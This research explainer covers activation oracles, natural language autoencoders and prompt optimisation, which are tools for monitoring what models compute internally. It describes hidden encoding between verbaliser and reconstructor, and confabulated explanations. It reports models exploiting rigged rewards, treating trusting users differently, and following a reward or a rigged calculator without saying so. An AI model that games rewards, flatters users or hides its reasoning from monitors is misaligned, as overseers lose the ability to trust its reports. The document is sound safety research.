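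Pretraining is therefore less likely than RL to distort the wording of a chain of thought, but no less likely to leave it incomplete. Although RL can distort the wording, its early stages often made models easier to monitor because they wrote more. Developers can also change an RL reward that damages the reasoning, whereas lower perplexity is the goal of pretraining itself. To avoid its effect on written reasoning, they have to accept a weaker base model and pay for the extra compute it needs to reason at greater length.

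## Interpretability tools that answer in words

When a model reasons without writing anything down, its activations still contain a record of that reasoning. People can't read activations directly, so researchers have trained language models to describe them in English. These descriptions are also model outputs, so they depend on training as a chain of thought does. Training a model to imitate correct descriptions requires someone to know which descriptions are correct. Researchers can use a reward instead, but the reward may not require descriptions to be readable or true.

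### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first two question marks are placeholders for two activations. At an early layer, the program adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

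h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector is as long as the one already there. Later layers process the sum as they would any other token's vector.

The oracles learn by supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers a question about an instruction the target model had received, such as to act like a pirate. In others, it answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

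The researchers had the text, so they could supply the right answers to questions about it. Nobody knows the answer to a question such as "What has the model concluded halfway through this proof?", so an oracle can only answer it by generalising from the questions about text.

Oracles can do this to some extent. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool, even though the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

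But oracles are often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to disprove, and that they confidently give made-up details when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle infers the words near the activation and paraphrases them.

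The question can also suggest a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

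### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the main subject of a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation and generates an explanation of it in words. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from the explanation alone. If the prediction is close, the explanation must contain information about the activation.

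Let h be an activation, scaled to length 1, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstruction. The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the reconstruction loss and V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If L is 0.2 and V is 0.8, the NLA explains 0.75 of the variance.

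This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "marinade" for every activation from a text about Korean history, and the reconstructor learned to turn "marinade" into a typical activation of that kind. The loss would be as low as if the word had been "Korea", and the same would be true of a readable but false word such as "Peru".

Unlike pretraining, NLA training optimizes a writer and a reader together and rewards them for communicating successfully, so a private code could easily develop between them.

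Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary when given the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

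RL follows, and each step has four parts:

1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector, and the explanation earns more reward the closer that vector is to the original.
3. RL makes the better explanations in each group more likely, while a KL penalty holds the verbaliser close to its supervised version.
4. The reconstructor takes one step of supervised training towards the original activations.

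After RL, the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Their explanations also became more useful for answering questions about the text or predicting the target model's behaviour, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

### What keeps the explanations readable

When the researchers skipped the supervised stage and started from plain copies of the target model, training was unstable and the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never processed an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved, so the reconstructor had evidently learned to use text that people couldn't read.

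With the supervised start and the KL penalty, the explanations stayed in English and even kept the short paragraphs and bold headings typical of Claude's writing. This fits the earlier derivation, which showed that a KL penalty preserves the starting model's relative probabilities for outputs that earn the same reward.

Writing quality still declined steadily during RL, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unsurprising because nothing rewarded good writing. The reward used a logarithm of the reconstruction error, which may explain part of the decline. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave much better writing at the same reconstruction quality.

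To test for hidden encoding, the researchers altered the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French made little difference, and the effect didn't grow during training. Rewriting explanations for coherence or cutting them to a few sentences worsened reconstruction more, but those changes also remove information. The researchers still think a hidden code would probably emerge with enough reinforcement learning.

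Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found no private code in one released NLA. When another model reworded an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to a different activation's explanation.

### Right theme, wrong details

An explanation in ordinary English can still be false. In one case, the target model had read a passage about Korean historical records. According to the explanation, the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The passage didn't mention that work, but a reader who concluded only that it was about Korean historical records would have been right.

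This pattern was common in the NLA for Opus 4.6. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's results, 64% of the NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details.

The reward may explain why a verbaliser names a source it can't identify. Suppose the squared error is 0.30 if the explanation names no source, 0.28 if it names a wrong but related one, and 0.26 if it names the right one. Even a wrong guess then gets a higher reward than naming no source, much as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised reward guessing over abstaining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this when they deleted individual claims from explanations. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then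 unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. If, for example, 40% of claims are true, and 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones do, then 67% of recurring claims are true. The researchers therefore read explanations mainly for themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several nearby tokens.

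This rule has limits because the descriptions of nearby tokens are not independent. The tokens' activations share much of their content, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake. The researchers also tested the rule only on claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

### Chalnev's independent version

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and published it in March 2026 as *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Chalnev trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to describe activations and another to reconstruct them. Training also began with about 50,000 supervised examples and continued with 4,000 steps of RL under a KL penalty. The examples were questions about model behaviour and predictions of nearby tokens, instead of summaries by Claude.

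The descriptions contained similar errors. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description kept the structure of the situation but had Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also measured how much information the text descriptions lost. A language model answered questions from the descriptions, and Chalnev compared the results with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers each trained directly on activations to answer one of the same questions.

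| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which of two languages is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on text in several languages raised the score on the language question to 78.5%, where chance is about 50%. Chalnev concluded that a probe is better if researchers already know what they want to ask.

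A description can also contain reasoning that the target model never did. If the describing model can infer from an activation that the text is a sum, it might solve the sum itself and report the answer. However, Chalnev's model gave the exact answer to only 46% of sums with one-digit answers and to none with two-digit answers, although a probe could read the first digit of the two-digit answers perfectly.

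### Whether better reconstruction makes explanations less true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during RL, but two later replications on smaller models found that it rose.

Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and a fifth of the data. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each claim against the text. The share of true claims fell from 21% after the supervised stage to 7.6% after RL, while variance explained rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

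They then repeated the training with summaries that Claude had written to be false. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The NLA trained on these summaries explained 0.33 of the variance before RL and 0.68 after it, almost as much as the ordinary one, although only 0.7% of its claims were true at the end.

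The two NLAs may have done almost equally well because of the few true statements they shared. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is particularly useful for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, which describes the last token, explained 0.67 of the variance. The false statements might also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn.

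RL removed text that didn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbaliser stopped writing it within the first 100 of 780 training steps. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that never changed left less room for text that earned reward. A false statement that varies with the activation can still help reconstruction, so RL may keep it.

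Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and tested four released by Anthropic. In the released NLAs, between 76% and 93% of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In the retrained ones, confabulation and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved. One text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

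These rates may overstate how often the tools misdescribe a model's thinking, because a judge who sees only the text might call a correct claim unsupported. For example, the model may already plan to end a line with "rabbit" when the text so far doesn't mention a rabbit.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the squared-error loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the loss doesn't reward the added information.

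The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, the explanation "horizontal" now earns a reward because it makes right the better guess.

| Target model and method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Classification accuracy from the explanation |
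|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary NLA | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary NLA | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B, ordinary NLA | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The new reward kept most of the usefulness and reduced both problems, but most claims were still unsupported. It rewards predicting the activation more fully, but it still doesn't reward truth directly. Lek and colleagues relied on automated judges, and they note that other differences between the runs could explain part of the improvement.

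Denamganaï's tests show why an explanation can contain false details and still reconstruct an activation well. The reconstructor matched an activation to its own explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations from other conversations. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it matched the activation to the original in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this is not clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own explanation as true, but such explanations are often partly false, which may have made the test harder to pass.

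All these versions use RL, as does a small reproduction, *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*. None uses best-of-N selection or repeated supervised training on the best explanations instead. Choosing the best of several outputs from the supervised verbaliser would probably keep the text readable, since the verbaliser's weights wouldn't change. It would do less to make the explanations true, because about four in five claims from Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA were already false before RL.

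### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

Researchers can test whether a claimed thought affects what a model does, though they can't directly check what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

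The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one resulting vector from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

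The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". It may have failed in other cases because the plan was spread over several tokens or stored mainly at another layer, or because the reconstruction was too imprecise. Where it succeeded, adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan.

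A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also said that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

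Both results suggest that the edited parts of the explanations described something the model was using, but they don't show that the rest was accurate. The rhyme explanation included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

Other interpretability methods can sometimes support an NLA's explanation. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported this. As with the addition of 36 and 59, the model's text didn't show how it had got its answer.

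### Learning strategies as written instructions

Prompt optimisation stores what a model learns as text, so there is no need to translate activations. The model's weights stay fixed, and a second language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the first model's prompt to increase its reward. If the best strategy exploits a flaw in the reward, the instructions will usually have to describe that strategy.

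Researchers compared GEPA, one such method, with RL on three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable:

- **Hints:** half of a set of multiple-choice questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
- **Trusting users:** the reward favoured agreeing with the mistaken ideas of users who had trusted AI advice before, but not those of sceptical users.
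- **Word chains:** the model linked words through common phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticised its own chain. Admitting flaws could lower its score.

A large majority of the prompts that led to frequent reward exploitation described it openly. RL-trained models with similar rates of exploitation mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought. In the second task, one optimised prompt told the model to check the user's history of trust or scepticism and then either confirm the user's belief or correct it. The RL-trained models very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

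A person can inspect such a prompt and delete the exploitative parts. When a language model did this instead, exploitation generally fell and performance on the intended task improved. Sometimes the model left in a harmless-looking phrase that still encouraged some exploitation.

The comparison favoured prompts because the researchers chose tasks in which a model could exploit the reward without written reasoning. On two of the three tasks, still no prompt earned as much reward as RL. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, and a prompt may omit an exploit that the model already used without being told.

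The prompts probably stayed readable for much the same reason that best-of-N outputs do. A language model with fixed weights proposed every revision, so the search covered only instructions this model was likely to write. Methods that search over arbitrary tokens can find prompts that look random but still change a model's behaviour.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Despite their errors, NLAs have helped researchers find problems. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model was treating the user as a foreign speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

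Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents investigated a model trained to have a hidden motive. Agents without access to the model's training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The compute needed to run an NLA limits how widely developers can use the method. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens.

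On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now gave more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that reading what models write will reveal less as they do more of their thinking internally. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May, it said that it tried to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them, and that it was working to make NLAs cheaper and more reliable.
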